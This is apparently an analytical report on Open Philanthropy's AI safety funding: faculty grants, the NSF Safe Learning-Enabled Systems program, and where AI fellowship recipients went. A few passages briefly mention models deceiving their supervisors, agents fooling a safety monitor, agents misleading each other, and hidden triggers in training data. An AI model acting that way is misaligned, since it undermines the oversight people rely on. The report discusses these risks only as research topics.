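Steinhardt did not need to be persuaded to work on safety. Besides advising Open Philanthropy, he has been a research scientist at OpenAI and has helped organize workshops and reading groups on alignment, according to SCAI's *Jacob Steinhardt* (2025), a biography from a Singapore conference on AI. Liang supervised his doctorate at Stanford, so the two labs are not fully independent tests of what faculty grants can do.

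Steinhardt's grant covered three named topics and what Open Philanthropy called "other areas of machine learning", a description that almost any project in the department would have met. Open Philanthropy was evidently relying more on his interests than on the wording, and it had known him long enough to judge them.

Like the effective altruists whom the Future of Life Institute funded in 2015, Steinhardt might have found another way to do the same research. That matters less than it would for a professor with other interests, because Steinhardt would probably have spent any freed money on more safety research.

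*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, the 2021 list of problems for academics that Steinhardt co-wrote with three others, is the lab's best-known contribution to the debate about academia. It bears directly on catastrophic risk and doesn't make any model more capable. But it needed hardly any computing, and four motivated researchers could probably have written it without a grant of $1,111,000. If the grant deserves credit, it is for supporting a lab where writing such papers was normal.

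A smaller project addressed one of the gaps that Hendrycks and Woodside saw in robustness research. Under a separate contract, Open Philanthropy reimbursed Steinhardt and three collaborators $2,351 for the technology costs of studying how well models withstand attacks that the models' designers did not foresee. A payment this small could hardly have displaced anything, and the project could easily have gone ahead on other funds.

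The funder also paid for teaching. Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Course Development Support (Jacob Steinhardt)* (2021) records $53,983 over two years for a course on forecasting, which Steinhardt developed with Danny Hernandez and Yan Zhang. Open Philanthropy had invited applications for courses on subjects relevant to its grantmaking. Supporters of field-building will like that a course can reach students who would never join a safety lab. Critics of donor influence on universities have more reason to object to this grant than to the robustness grants, because the funder was helping to decide what students learn.

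### Aleksander Madry

Madry's grant is the hardest of the four to judge because Open Philanthropy's description gives a subject, adversarial robustness, but no particular problems. The $1,430,000 came to about $477,000 a year, enough for about four students at the per-student rate of Liang's grant, compared with one for Kolter's grant.

Madry was already a leading researcher on adversarial attacks, so his lab would very likely have kept studying them without the grant. He also directed MIT's Center for Deployable Machine Learning, and anyone who wants to deploy a model has a reason to make it reliable, even if they never think about catastrophe. Both facts suggest a low redirected share. But the grant may have paid for students he could not otherwise have taken on, or for harder problems than his other funders would support. The lab's accounts and the funded students' papers could show which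 happened.

The value of the research depends on the kind of robustness Madry's students worked on. Going by the results of Ren and colleagues, a lab studying robustness to deliberate attacks is unlikely to be presenting general AI progress as safety progress, or to be speeding up AI. Its defenses may not work for language models, but the habit of thinking like an attacker should still be useful there, and Madry soon took a job that required it.

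### Renewals and evaluations

Open Philanthropy renewed Liang's support in November 2021 with $1.5 million over three years, about 50% more per year than before. The renewal suggests it was satisfied, but this is weaker evidence than a change of mind would have been, because it had said in 2017 that it was optimistic about renewing. In its announcement, which was only a few lines long, Open Philanthropy did not name any paper, student or result. It hoped the money would speed up technical progress and help bring younger researchers into alignment, but it did not repeat its 2017 aim of further establishing AI safety as a field.

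Steinhardt's support grew most, and most of the new money went to computing. In March 2022 Open Philanthropy paid for a computing cluster for his lab and for researchers at Russell's center. Longterm Wiki's *Hofvarpnir Studios — Compute Cluster for AI Safety Research* gives the amount as $1,443,540 over three years. Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Compute Resources for AI Safety Research* (2025) records another $2,587,634 over three years for the lab to buy computing power. The two awards total about $4 million, more than three and a half times the 2019 grant. Open Philanthropy also gave $100,000 toward running the lab.

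Computing grants may have a higher redirected share than grants for students. Universities have far fewer chips than companies do, so some experiments would not happen without the money. But the same machines can run almost any experiment, including one that makes models more capable. The funder said Steinhardt, his students and others at Berkeley would use the 2025 purchase for research related to AI safety, but it would have to check what they ran to know whether they did.

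Dragan's lab received a further $775,000 in February 2025, more than three years after the original four-year term would have ended. Open Philanthropy's *UC Berkeley — InterACT Lab* (2025) describes a lab that helps AI agents work with, around and in support of people. It does not mention the 2017 project or Levine, so the award looks more like new support for Dragan than a renewal. Open Philanthropy also gave $59,400 for her lab through the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a nonprofit that helps university safety groups.

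It is less clear what happened to Madry's support. Open Philanthropy's list of grants, *Massachusetts Institute of Technology*, shows awards for AI research in 2022, 2023 and 2025 to Neil Thompson's group, the economists of computing whose funding caused the earlier dispute. If Madry's grant lapsed, that would be weak evidence about the quality of the research, because he was on leave from MIT by the time it would have come up for renewal. Open Philanthropy also remained interested in the subject. It first supported Aditi Raghunathan at Carnegie Mellon in August 2021 and later gave her $343,235 for research on adversarial examples.

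None of these later announcements contains an evaluation of the earlier research, although Open Philanthropy had written one for the Future of Life Institute's projects in its April 2017 update. A similar review of these four labs would be better evidence than the renewals, since a funder can renew a grant because it trusts the professor, because students need paying, or because the research went well.

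### The professors' later jobs

Supporters of faculty grants hoped to influence the people who would one day build advanced AI. By that standard, the results from the four labs look impressive. Dragan went on leave from Berkeley to head AI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, according to Underline's *Anca Dragan*. Steinhardt became chief executive of Transluce, a nonprofit that develops tools for understanding AI systems, and remains a professor at Berkeley. Liang continued to lead research at Stanford. Madry ran a team at OpenAI whose stated job was to assess catastrophic risk.

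The grants deserve credit only for the difference they made. For each professor, that difference is

(chance of the job with the grant − chance without it) × value of the job.

A professor's appointment to a prominent job can be weak evidence that a grant to her was worthwhile, because the grant deserves credit only for how much it raised her chance of getting the job. To use invented numbers, if a good head of safety at a leading developer is worth as much as $20 million of safety research, a grant that raises a professor's chance of getting that job from 10% to 12% deserves $400,000 of credit. It deserves none if her chance would have been the same without it, however well she does the job.

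Dragan's appointment is weak evidence of the grant's effect, because she was already working on value alignment before she received it in 2017 and Google DeepMind had plenty of other reasons to hire her. The grant may have given her practical experience with learning robots that she would otherwise have lacked. Steinhardt had even stronger ties to the field before his grant, so leading a safety organization was a natural next step.

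By contrast, Levine's company, Physical Intelligence, develops AI models for robots that can do many different tasks. CITRIS, a University of California research center, reported that the company had raised $400 million at a valuation of more than $2 billion. By March 2026, the company was discussing a valuation of more than $11 billion, according to Bloomberg's *AI Robotics Lab in Talks to Nab $1 Billion* (2026).

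For the 2017 project, Levine and Dragan needed robots that learn continuously so they could study how such robots misbehave. The company's goals are uncomfortably close to building the same kind of robot. Heater (2026) introduced an interview with Levine, *Sergey Levine on Why Real-World Data Will Define Physical AI*, by saying that the hard part of robotics is building systems that improve from real-world experience, handle unusual cases and work on different robots. A critic could say that a safety funder helped train someone to build more capable machines.

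The charge is hard to support in full. Levine had built robots that learned to grasp and push objects before the grant, and investors have since put hundreds of millions of dollars into his company, far more than the $1.45 million gift he shared with Dragan. Handling unusual cases is also part of making a robot safe. But his career shows that paying an established professor to spend 20% of his time on safety for four years does not commit him to the subject afterwards.

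Madry's career supports both readings at different times. He joined OpenAI in 2023, before his three-year MIT grant ended, and led its new Preparedness team. Infobae's *El exjefe de seguridad de OpenAI volvió a la empresa* (2026) lists the team's subjects as cyberattacks, biological threats and the possibility of models acting with more autonomy. Someone who has spent years looking for ways to break models is well suited to that work, so this is a plausible route from ordinary robustness research to work on catastrophic risk. It depended on Madry moving to a company, not on anyone there adopting a defense from his lab.

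Madry led OpenAI's Preparedness team for about a year. In July 2024 OpenAI moved him to a job focused on AI reasoning, which is mainly a capability. CNBC reported that the company said he would still do core safety work. According to Reuters' *OpenAI reassigns AI safety leader Madry, The Information reports* (2024), Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that Madry was working on a "very important research project" and that two other executives would take over Preparedness in the meantime. A reader could credit the grant with a safety leader or accuse it of supplying a company with a capabilities researcher, depending on which of the two jobs they counted.

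Madry left in May 2026 to work on how AI could transform the economy. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, wrote that the Financial Times had reported the disbandment of Madry's old team in July, while OpenAI said that the team remained. Either way, a professor who takes a safety job at a developer has no guarantee that the job or the team will last.

In October 2026 Madry announced that he was going back. His new work with OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concerns the pace and implications of AI progress. La Nación's *Prioridad central* (2026) quotes his announcement, in which he said that when he left, he had thought making AI more useful to people mattered most. He said the world had since entered "a different regime of AI progress", and that solving the safety problems of increasingly capable AI now had to become a central priority.

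The grantee's change of mind is striking, but it came about five years after the grant, and he attributed it to what AI systems had become able to do. If professors turn to catastrophic risk mainly when the danger looks close, many would do so without a foundation's help. An early grant could still help by ensuring that they already know how to study the problem by then.

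## The joint program with the National Science Foundation

Open Philanthropy chose Liang, Madry and the other professors itself, but in 2023 it gave money to a government agency, the National Science Foundation (NSF), and let the agency pick the research. The NSF announced the program, called Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, that February, with Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures as partners. A learning-enabled system is any system that includes machine learning, such as a self-driving car or software that helps doctors choose treatments.

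NSF planned to spend $20 million over two rounds, with deadlines on May 26, 2023, and January 16, 2024. Open Philanthropy gave $5 million, about twice its largest faculty grant, for research on ways to guarantee the safety of machine learning systems. It filed the donation under potential risks from advanced AI.

Open Philanthropy had little say over who received the money. NSF's call for proposals, *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023), put the agency in charge of the review and the decisions, usually with advice from three to ten outside experts. Open Philanthropy could observe the process, read the proposals and unsigned reviews, and later see the projects' progress reports, but its employees could not take part in any proposal. Professors therefore had to persuade other academics instead of a foundation, which makes the program the clearest test of what a safety donation buys when academics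 choose the projects.

### What applicants had to show

NSF wanted evidence that a whole system was safe, including the parts that don't learn. Every proposal had to:

1. describe the learning components and say why they suited the system;
2. state in plain English what safety meant for that system, in terms precise enough to prove or test;
3. explain why those safety properties were critical;
4. list the assumptions about the surroundings under which they would hold;
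5. provide techniques for establishing how far the system had them;
6. check those techniques through simulation, prototypes and work with actual systems.

For a hospital delivery robot, the safety property might be that the robot never touches a patient, and one assumption might be that patients walk no faster than two meters per second. The team would build a tool to estimate how often the robot touches a patient, then check those estimates in a simulator and on a real robot. NSF offered up to $800,000 for smaller projects and up to $1.5 million for larger ones, which had to include experiments on an actual system.

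NSF also would not fund projects that improved safety mainly as a side effect of better performance on ordinary tasks. Hendrycks and Woodside had argued for a similar but stricter rule. More surprisingly, NSF excluded research on securing systems against adversaries, so many of the professors with robustness grants from Open Philanthropy would have needed a different project to apply.

The dangers in NSF's description of the program are rare events, unfamiliar conditions and "unknown unknowns". It doesn't mention human extinction, artificial general intelligence or people losing control of AI, but some of its wording is close to the concerns of people who worry about catastrophe. NSF listed "competently achieving unintended objectives" among the failures it wanted to prevent, which is what Levine and Dragan's robot does when it empties its container. NSF also welcomed methods for reverse-engineering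 the internal logic of models, and it allowed research on general systems that other people adapt to many uses, a description that fits large language models. A professor worried about catastrophic risk could have applied without disguising her interests, but the review criteria gave her no extra credit for them.

The demand for precise guarantees probably did more to determine who applied. Engineers can define a collision exactly, but as one of Leech's critics pointed out, nobody has an equally exact definition of a chatbot misleading its user. *Science of Safe AI* (2025), a report on a workshop for the program's researchers, notes that most of them came from control theory, formal methods (the use of mathematical proof to check software) or the study of cyber-physical systems, in which computers run physical machinery. It describes the safety of robots and other autonomous systems as the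 "catalyst" for the program.

### What NSF funded

In the first round NSF funded 11 projects for $10.9 million, slightly more than the nine awards and $10 million it had planned. Its announcement summarizes each project in a sentence or two.

| Universities | Subject | Group |
|---|---|---|
| Harvard | Checks and fail-safes for generative AI | Generative models |
| UCLA, Illinois | Safety of AI that generates sequences | Generative models |
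| Wisconsin–Madison | Detecting data outside the normal range | General methods |
| Michigan, Arizona State, Ohio State | Guarantees for reinforcement learning | General methods |
| Princeton | A supervisor that monitors robots and intervenes | Robots and control |
| Virginia Tech, UC Berkeley | Power systems in rare events | Robots and control |
| Pennsylvania | Reinforcement learning with precise safety constraints | Robots and control |
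| Pennsylvania, UC Berkeley | Safe learning in unknown environments | Robots and control |
| Illinois, South Carolina | Autonomous systems that adapt to unknown obstacles | Robots and control |
| Virginia | Stress tests for self-driving software | Robots and control |
| Nebraska–Lincoln, Augusta | Safety assessment of autonomous systems | Robots and control |

By this count, two projects concern language models or other general-purpose models, seven concern robots, vehicles or control systems, and two concern methods that could apply to either. A few placements are debatable. The two Pennsylvania projects are in the robotics group because members of the university's GRASP robotics laboratory worked on both (Mallon, 2023, *GRASP Faculty Members Awarded Two Inaugural NSF SLES Grants*). NSF's summary of the UCLA project doesn't mention language models by name, though they are the best-known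 systems that generate sequences.

None of the 11 summaries describes a failure that could cause harm on a global scale. The Harvard project comes closest, with "Near and Long Term" in its title. Under a looser standard that counts any potentially fatal accident, the self-driving projects would qualify, and the power systems project might too. The full abstracts may describe dangers that the summaries omit.

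The second round is harder to judge. Three of its awards, from the autumn of 2024, went to projects at Illinois on large language models, at Georgia Tech on control theory, and at Purdue on testing self-driving cars in near-collisions. NSF could make about nine awards, so these three are too few to show whether the balance between chatbots and machines changed.

The Georgia Tech abstract shows how little can be learned from a proposal's vocabulary. It appears in CPS-VO's *Improving Safety by Synthesizing Interacting Model-based and Model-free Learning Approaches*, a page on a website for cyber-physical systems researchers. Several of the abstract's sentences repeat the call almost word for word, including the complaint that researchers evaluate ordinary systems "pointwise with respect to a fixed test set". NSF also told applicants to begin their titles with "SLES", the program's initials.

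### Three awards, from language models to small cars

The Harvard researchers set out to develop ways of deploying generative AI, such as ChatGPT, with mathematical assurances that it will not stray from its intended behavior, using checks and fail-safes that remain effective over time. Of the first-round projects, this one is the most obviously connected to catastrophic risk. Its value depends on whether anyone can prove something useful about such complicated systems.

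The Illinois project falls in the middle because it studies general-purpose models but is mainly about everyday errors. Adams (2024) reported in *Improving the safety of LLM foundation models* that Han Zhao and Tong Zhang had received $800,000 to measure how often language models contradict themselves or make things up. Developers often pay people to label a model's answers as safe or unsafe, but this is slow and the labelers disagree. Zhao and Zhang proposed to compute scores automatically from the model's output using optimal transport, a branch of mathematics for measuring the effort needed to turn one distribution into another. They would compare answers with documents from the internet to help estimate how far to trust a model. They could then retrain open models to make unsafe answers less likely, and improve closed ones by changing the prompts.

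One of the project's three goals is "alignment safety", which here means serving the user's objectives, particularly by avoiding false or misleading answers. A model that invents a diagnosis does not meet this goal, but one that covertly pursued its own aims still might.

The Nebraska and Augusta project is at the far end. Augusta University's *Foundations of Qualitative and Quantitative Safety Assessment of Learning-enabled Systems* lists collisions with other vehicles, bicycles and pedestrians as the hazards to avoid. The researchers are developing a version of temporal logic, a formal language for rules about what must happen over time, such as "the car always stays clear of pedestrians". Their version allows for uncertainty, so a tool could report how safe the car is as well as whether it obeys the rule. According to the abstract, they will test their tools in a simulator and on F1Tenth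 cars, which are small self-driving vehicles. The grant-search site FindGrants reproduces the abstract, including its credit to Open Philanthropy.

This is useful engineering, but to reduce catastrophic risk, someone would have to extend the method from small cars to systems whose goals and surroundings are much harder to describe. *Science of Safe AI* acknowledges that formal verification scales badly and often can't handle properties that depend on meaning. It cites a 2019 paper by Robin Jia, Aditi Raghunathan, Percy Liang and a colleague as an example of proving limits on a network's behavior, but adds that strong limits are hard to achieve for large language models. Jia, Raghunathan and Liang all received money from Open Philanthropy at some point, so Open Philanthropy is familiar with the problem from its own grants.

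The Princeton project may transfer more easily. Its supervisor monitors what a robot does and steps in when necessary, without having to prove in advance that the robot is safe. Developers could monitor an AI agent in a similar way if the supervisor can recognize a dangerous action and the agent can't fool it.

### What $5 million bought

The best argument for the program is that it attracted public money. If the $20 million included Open Philanthropy's donation, NSF put in $3 for every $1 from Open Philanthropy. Whether the donation led NSF to spend more on safety research depends on what NSF would have funded otherwise.

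Suppose, first, that all of NSF's $15 million would otherwise have gone to research with no bearing on safety. The donation then produced $20 million of new work in the program's subjects. If the first-round proportions held throughout and all projects cost the same, about $3.6 million of that went to generative models. A donor who saw no value in the other projects would have done better to spend the $5 million directly on generative models. The program breaks even if a dollar of the other research is worth at least 8 cents of research on generative models. At 20 cents, the figure that Leech's discount implies for ordinary academic work, the program is worth about $6.9 million of research on generative models.

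If half of NSF's share would have gone to the same kinds of research anyway, the donation produced only $12.5 million of new work, and the break-even value rises to about 27 cents. These calculations leave out any influence on unsuccessful applicants, which could be substantial if American computer scientists respond to funding calls as Mancuso and Broström's Swedish applicants seemed to.

NSF was already funding related subjects. CPS-VO lists the Georgia Tech and Purdue awards among other 2024 NSF grants for cyber-physical systems, including radar for small drones and robots that monitor construction sites. Some of the program's winners could plausibly have gotten cyber-physical systems grants instead. Tucker reported that one of the researchers working with Naira Hovakimyan, the leader of the Illinois and South Carolina team, was a former postdoctoral researcher in her lab. An existing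 partnership makes a complete change of direction less likely, though it doesn't prove that the research was old.

### Legitimacy, or a new title for reliability engineering

Supporters can fairly claim that the program gave safety research official standing. NSF's director, Sethuraman Panchanathan, said its commitment sent "a clear message to the AI research community" that the agency considered safety paramount. Hovakimyan called her award "very prestigious". A young professor can list an NSF award without explaining effective altruism to a hiring committee.

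But the program gave standing to a particular kind of safety. Potomac Officers Club's *NSF Pursuing AI-Based Safe Learning-Enabled Systems Research* reported that Michael Littman, who directed one of the NSF divisions involved, described the challenge as developing completely safe software and hoped for programs that improve with use instead of degrading. An engineer who had never heard of catastrophic risk from AI could share both goals. If the prestige goes to people who keep small cars from crashing, it may not help a student who wants to study whether models deceive their supervisors.

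The workshop is the best sign that the program reached beyond its original engineers. Rajeev Alur, a computer scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, organized it in February 2025 and invited specialists in machine learning theory and language processing as well as the funded researchers. Chaowei Xiao, whose own grant from Open Philanthropy was for adversarial robustness, attended. One of the four working groups discussed attacks on language models and AI agents, although NSF had excluded security from the call. Participants considered hidden triggers in training data, groups of agents that mislead each other, and models that reason at length before answering. These subjects are much closer to the risks of advanced AI than most of the first-round projects. The workshop's report also argues that companies neglect safety because it is hard to make money from, which makes it a good subject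 for public funding.

However, a day of discussion takes little commitment, and people can enjoy a workshop and then return to their usual robotics research. Applicants who narrowly lost would make a good comparison group for testing whether the program changed anyone's research, but NSF keeps their names confidential, so the agency would have to help. Such a study would benefit from the rule that winners must acknowledge both NSF and the donor in their publications.

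Most of the first-round money appears to have gone to reliability engineering, and a smaller part to work on systems that could plausibly become dangerous on a large scale. This is roughly what NSF had asked for. The call never required applicants to address catastrophe, so critics can't reasonably accuse the winners of disguising their work. If anyone at Open Philanthropy was disappointed by the result, the time to negotiate different wording was before the call was published, because the donor had no influence after that.

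### After 2024

NSF appears not to have held a third round. Its *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* page is now labeled "Archived", with no reason given. The program probably ended as scheduled, since the call covered only the 2023 and 2024 fiscal years. The federal cuts of 2025 may have made a successor harder to fund, but nothing on the page connects them to the program. The June 2025 workshop report refers to "the first two iterations" of the call, so its organizers may have hoped for more rounds.

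The research itself continues. The Georgia Tech and Purdue awards run until September 2027, and NSF allowed its larger projects up to four years.

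## Where the funded PhD students went

Supporters of the faculty grants hoped the grants would train people who later worked on catastrophic risk. One way to test this is to look at the careers of fellows in the Open Phil AI Fellowship, a related program that paid PhD students directly. At least 11 of its 41 fellows studied under a professor who received one of the fifteen main faculty grants. Open Philanthropy published the fellows' names, so anyone can look up what they did next.

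### Five classes of fellows

According to Open Philanthropy's *AI Fellowship*, each fellow received a stipend of $40,000 a year through the fifth year of the PhD, along with tuition, fees and $10,000 for research costs. Fellows could freely change topics and take the money to another research group or university, which gave them more freedom than most students on a professor's grant have.

In the program's later years, applicants wrote a two-page statement explaining how their work related to catastrophic risk. Open Philanthropy thought a student's motives and reasoning could reveal more than their immediate plans. It said in *Open Phil AI Fellowship — 2018 Class* that it had chosen people for their academic record, technical knowledge and careful reasoning, and because they wanted to put the "long-term, large-scale impacts of AI" at the center of their work. It repeated that phrase for every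 later class.

| Class | Fellows | Applicants | Approximate amount |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 2018 | 7 | more than 180 | $1,245,000 |
| 2019 | 8 | more than 175 | $2,325,000 |
| 2020 | 10 | more than 380 | $2,300,000 |
| 2021 | 5 | 397 | $1,300,000 |
| 2022 | 11 | not given | $1,840,000 |

The records for 2021 conflict. Open Philanthropy announced four fellows and about $1 million, but named five people. The figures in the table come from Good Ventures. By those figures, the five classes cost about $9 million, roughly two-thirds of the total for the main faculty grants. That is about $220,000 per fellow.

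A July 2025 copy of Open Philanthropy's list of fellowship grants includes no class after 2022. The funder describes the program as "on pause until further notice" and doesn't give a date or a reason.

### The class of 2018

The seven fellows from 2018 have had the longest to finish their degrees and settle into careers. This section groups them by the main work that each fellow or their institution most recently described. Work counts as safety work on catastrophic risk only if the description mentions harm on a global scale or keeping control of systems more capable than people. Work on making AI systems dependable, fair or understandable is a separate group, work on making general-purpose models more capable is another, and everything else is "other".

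- Safety work on catastrophic risk: none.
- Reliability, fairness or interpretability: three. Aditi Raghunathan is an assistant professor at Carnegie Mellon who studies how leading models fail and tries to make them robust and safe, according to Princeton University, where she gave a talk in April 2026. Princeton University's *Ruth Fong* describes a lecturer who teaches introductory courses and develops ways to understand trained models. Bosch's *Felix Berkenkamp* listed him in 2024 as a research scientist working on systems that stay within safety limits while they learn.
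- Capabilities: two. Noam Brown works on reasoning models at OpenAI. Janner, in *Michael Janner*, his personal website, gave his subjects at OpenAI in 2025 as large language models, reinforcement learning and ChatGPT.
- Other: two. Maddison, in *Chris J. Maddison*, says he wants to build AI for medicine and biology at the University of Toronto. Jon Gauthier is a postdoctoral researcher in San Francisco, where Gauthier models how people understand and produce language.

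Two of these classifications are debatable. Raghunathan's research on the failures of leading models comes close to work on catastrophic risk, and Maddison also studies how capabilities emerge during training. Reclassifying both would make the counts one, two, three and one.

Either way, this is a poor result for a program that chose people for their interest in the long-term effects of AI, but the sample is very small. Even if 30% of all fellows eventually went into work on catastrophic risk, a class of seven would contain none of them about 8% of the time (0.7⁷). The result also can't be generalized to the other 34 fellows, some of whom were much closer to the subject when they applied.

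The class looks better as a source of academics. Four of the seven were still at universities at last report, and Raghunathan and Maddison run their own research groups. By 2020, Maddison had already helped to supervise another fellow, Dami Choi. Open Philanthropy's *Open Phil AI Fellowship — 2020 Class* lists her as his student at Toronto, interested in making neural network training faster, more reliable and easier to interpret. Supporters of academic funding had this kind of chain in mind, though faster training advances capabilities.

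### Contrasting careers

Raghunathan was a second-year student of Percy Liang's at Stanford when she won the fellowship. She wanted to make machine learning provably reliable and fair, especially against adversaries. She still works on reliability, so the fellowship doesn't appear to have changed her subject, although it may have helped her stay with it. ICLR's conference biography, *Aditi Raghunathan*, lists Open Philanthropy, Apple and Google among her group's funders.

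Her career also shows how easily a funder can count the same success more than once. An evaluator who separately reviewed Liang's 2017 grant, her fellowship and the later support for her own lab would count her as a success for each.

Brown came to the fellowship from game theory. At Carnegie Mellon he had helped create Libratus, the first AI system to beat top professionals at no-limit poker. In *RL for LLMs*, a 2026 lecture at Stanford, Brown attributed most of the progress in AI since 2019 to larger amounts of data and computing. He then presented reasoning models as another way to scale, because they can use more computing while they work on an answer. According to Palazzolo, in *OpenAI Researcher Says GPT-5.6 is Better at AI Research*, Brown believes OpenAI's GPT-5.6 model outdoes most human interns at AI research. Many people who worry about catastrophic risk regard AI that can do AI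 research as one of the main dangers, because it could make AI progress too fast for safety research to keep up.

Brown was already building systems that reason strategically before Open Philanthropy funded him, so the fellowship probably deserves little blame for his later work. It probably deserves little credit for Raghunathan's work for the same reason.

Aidan Gomez, a 2019 fellow at Oxford, went furthest toward building advanced AI. Open Philanthropy said at the time that he was looking for ways to scale single neural networks "towards trillions of parameters" and that he took a humanist view of the uses and risks of machine learning. He is now chief executive of Cohere, an AI company founded around 2019. In October 2026 the Canadian government promised to invest up to C$1.6 billion in it (Global News, *Ottawa to invest up to $1.6B in Canadian AI firm Cohere*). Cohere was seeking up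 to C$7 billion in the same funding round, partly for the computing it needs to train "frontier-level" models for businesses (Cohere, 2026).

Gomez may run Cohere more carefully because he once spent time with people worried about catastrophe, but the company's work with the Canadian AI Safety Institute is weak evidence of this. The government said that work would continue. Companies have many reasons to cooperate with a government that is investing in them, and nothing connects Cohere's decision to the fellowship.

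Dan Hendrycks, from the class of 2020, is the clearest case of a fellow who went on to work on catastrophic risk. He has since co-written *Pragmatic AI Safety* and *Safetywashing*, and has probably done more than any other fellow to bring academics into the subject. He was already working on safety when Open Philanthropy selected him. He was then in his second year at Berkeley under Jacob Steinhardt and Dawn Song, trying to identify the components of safe AI and to measure how well models matched human values.

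Ethan Perez, who was in the same class, is harder to categorize from his biography. At New York University he was studying how a model could learn to answer questions that people can't answer themselves. He thought ordinary supervised learning couldn't do this because nobody can supply the correct answers to learn from. This is close to the problem of scalable oversight, but it is also a way to make models more capable. His biography mentioned neither safety nor alignment, so someone sorting fellows by keywords would have counted him as a capabilities researcher and might have missed one of the more relevant projects in the class.

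### Why the counts do not show an effect

Suppose someone traced all 41 fellows and found that 12 worked on catastrophic risk. The fellowship's effect would be 12 minus the number who would have done so without it. That number could be large, because Open Philanthropy chose people partly for their interest in the long-term effects of AI.

The natural comparison for the fellows is with applicants who narrowly missed out. If 10 of 41 such applicants also ended up working on catastrophic risk, the fellowship added about two careers, at roughly $4.5 million each. If only four did, it added eight, at about $1.1 million each. The number of successful fellows is the same in both cases, so a donor can't tell from a list of them which estimate is closer to the truth.

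There should be many applicants who narrowly missed a fellowship and could be compared with those who received one. Open Philanthropy accepted about one in 79 applicants in 2021, and it had their statements, CVs and letters of recommendation. Nobody appears to have published what happened to the people it rejected. The comparison would be imperfect, because the funder automatically considered fellowship applicants for a separate program of early-career grants, so some rejected students may have received Open Philanthropy's money anyway.

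Applying could also have changed the applicants, as it may have changed the Swedish scientists Mancuso and Broström studied. Hundreds of doctoral students had to show interest in the long-term effects of AI to compete for this fellowship. If writing the application led some of them to take catastrophic risk seriously, comparing winners with losers would understate the program's effect. But the applicants may already have been moving in that direction.

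Many fellows could also have studied without the $40,000 a year, and those with other support were unlikely to leave research for lack of it. The funder welcomed students who already had scholarships, and several of those it chose had won other support. Raghunathan held a Google PhD fellowship, according to Schmidt Sciences' *Aditi Raghunathan*. CIFAR's *Chris J. Maddison* lists a Google DeepMind scholarship from 2016. Lydia Liu, a 2019 fellow, also had a Microsoft fellowship, and Clare Lyle, a 2020 fellow, was a Rhodes Scholar.

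The fellowship would have to benefit such students in some other way. Open Philanthropy planned to bring fellows together once or twice a year to learn about each other's work and meet other researchers. A student in a department where nobody discussed catastrophic risk might have gained a lot from these meetings, even if the stipend only replaced other money. Friendships are hard to evaluate, but the funder could at least have asked fellows which research problems they thought mattered most, both before and after, and who had changed their minds.

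People who study training programs outside universities face the same difficulty. *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* collected career data on more than 600 alumni of other fellowships, but it included only those who mentioned the program on LinkedIn, and someone who left the field has less reason to do so. The analysis also relied on a subjective judgment about who worked in AI safety, and its author called the results directional. A complete list of names, like Open Philanthropy's, leaves no alumni out, but it still needs a comparison group.

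### How the class of 2022 differed

The last class, in 2022, had much stronger ties to safety from the start. In Open Philanthropy's *Open Phil AI Fellowship — 2022 Class*, seven of the 11 biographies used some form of the word "align" to describe the fellow's research. Only three of the 30 fellows chosen from 2018 to 2021 had biographies that did so: Smitha Milli in 2019, Hendrycks in 2020 and Collin Burns in 2021.

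Some of that change could be fashion, since the word became more common and researchers adopt words that funders like. Qian Huang's biography was about aligning machine reasoning with human reasoning, which isn't quite the same subject. Adam Gleave's didn't use the word, though he studied how systems learn what people value and whether systems better than any human at a narrow task can still be tricked into failing.

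Sorting the fellows by subject gives a similar result. Eight of the 2022 fellows described work on getting AI systems to pursue what people want or on keeping those systems safe as they become more capable, compared with five of the previous 30. Erik Jenner was directly concerned with the long term and wanted methods that would still work on "arbitrarily powerful" systems. Three of the 2022 fellows, including Jenner, had already worked or interned at Stuart Russell's safety center at Berkeley, and a fourth, Cassidy Laidlaw, had Russell as an advisor.

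So the class of 2022 will probably produce more careers in catastrophic risk than the class of 2018, even if the fellowship had no effect. An evaluator who combined all five classes might credit the program with a success that came from changes in the applicant pool. The Future of Life Institute also paid half the cost of five of the 2022 fellows, so those students are less likely to have depended on Open Philanthropy.

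The earlier classes are a fairer test of whether funding and a community of peers can interest outsiders in safety research, because they included more outsiders. Judging by the 2018 class, most of them stayed close to their existing subjects. This fits studies of other scientists, which found that grants usually change people's research topics only slightly. It is also to be expected, since the fellowship explicitly let students choose their own subjects.

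The 2022 fellows may still have been a good investment. Committed students, like committed professors, may do more useful work if they have more time and better contacts. That benefit would be in the quality or amount of their research, which a count of who works in safety doesn't measure.

### Industry pay and safety jobs at developers

Even a student who wants to stay in academic safety research may have to give up a lot of money to do so. The Berkman Klein Center's *How sky-high AI pay warps science* summarizes a Nature article by Nathan Sanders and Bruce Schneier, who argue that very high salaries discourage people from doing research at universities. They cite Meta's offer of $250 million over four years to a single researcher. That is more than 27 times the cost of all five classes of the fellowship.

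Hardly anyone gets an offer like that, and a typical doctoral student would be choosing among much smaller offers. Still, a foundation can't compete on salary. Sanders and Schneier want institutions to compete on the integrity of their missions and fair treatment of people, which may work better for researchers who already care about a mission. For the others, a fellowship is temporary funding for training that makes them attractive to companies.

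Hendrycks and Woodside's argument that one funded student can lead to many is weaker for graduates who go to companies, because they usually have no doctoral students to train. In the class of 2018, the two fellows who joined a leading AI developer both went to work on capabilities.

Open Philanthropy would probably have counted a graduate who joined a developer's safety team as a success. On its fellowship page, it named teams at DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic among the groups working on alignment, and promised to do its best to support fellows who wanted to work outside academia. The fellowship's purpose was to make catastrophe less likely, wherever the fellow worked. Developers have the most advanced models and decide how to release them, so a good safety researcher there can test things that no university can and perhaps stop a bad release.

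Such a job may count for less than it seems. The developer can move a safety researcher to other work, as OpenAI did with Aleksander Madry, and may not let her publish results that embarrass it. It would also usually have hired someone else for the post. If the next candidate was nearly as good, the fellow adds only the difference between them, although having more trained people available might let the developer build a bigger team.

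The same reasoning reduces the harm that critics could attribute to fellows in capabilities research. OpenAI would have hired other people to work on reasoning models if Brown and Janner had gone elsewhere, though perhaps not people as good. The reasoning applies less well to Gomez because he was a founder, and founders are harder to replace than employees.

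## Whether the grants made safety research respectable

Supporters also say that by paying well-known professors to work on safety, Open Philanthropy made the subject acceptable to other academics, an effect that lists of papers and careers can't show. Academics did become more open to it after 2017. But language models became useful over the same years, and they would have drawn attention to safety even if no foundation had paid for research on it.

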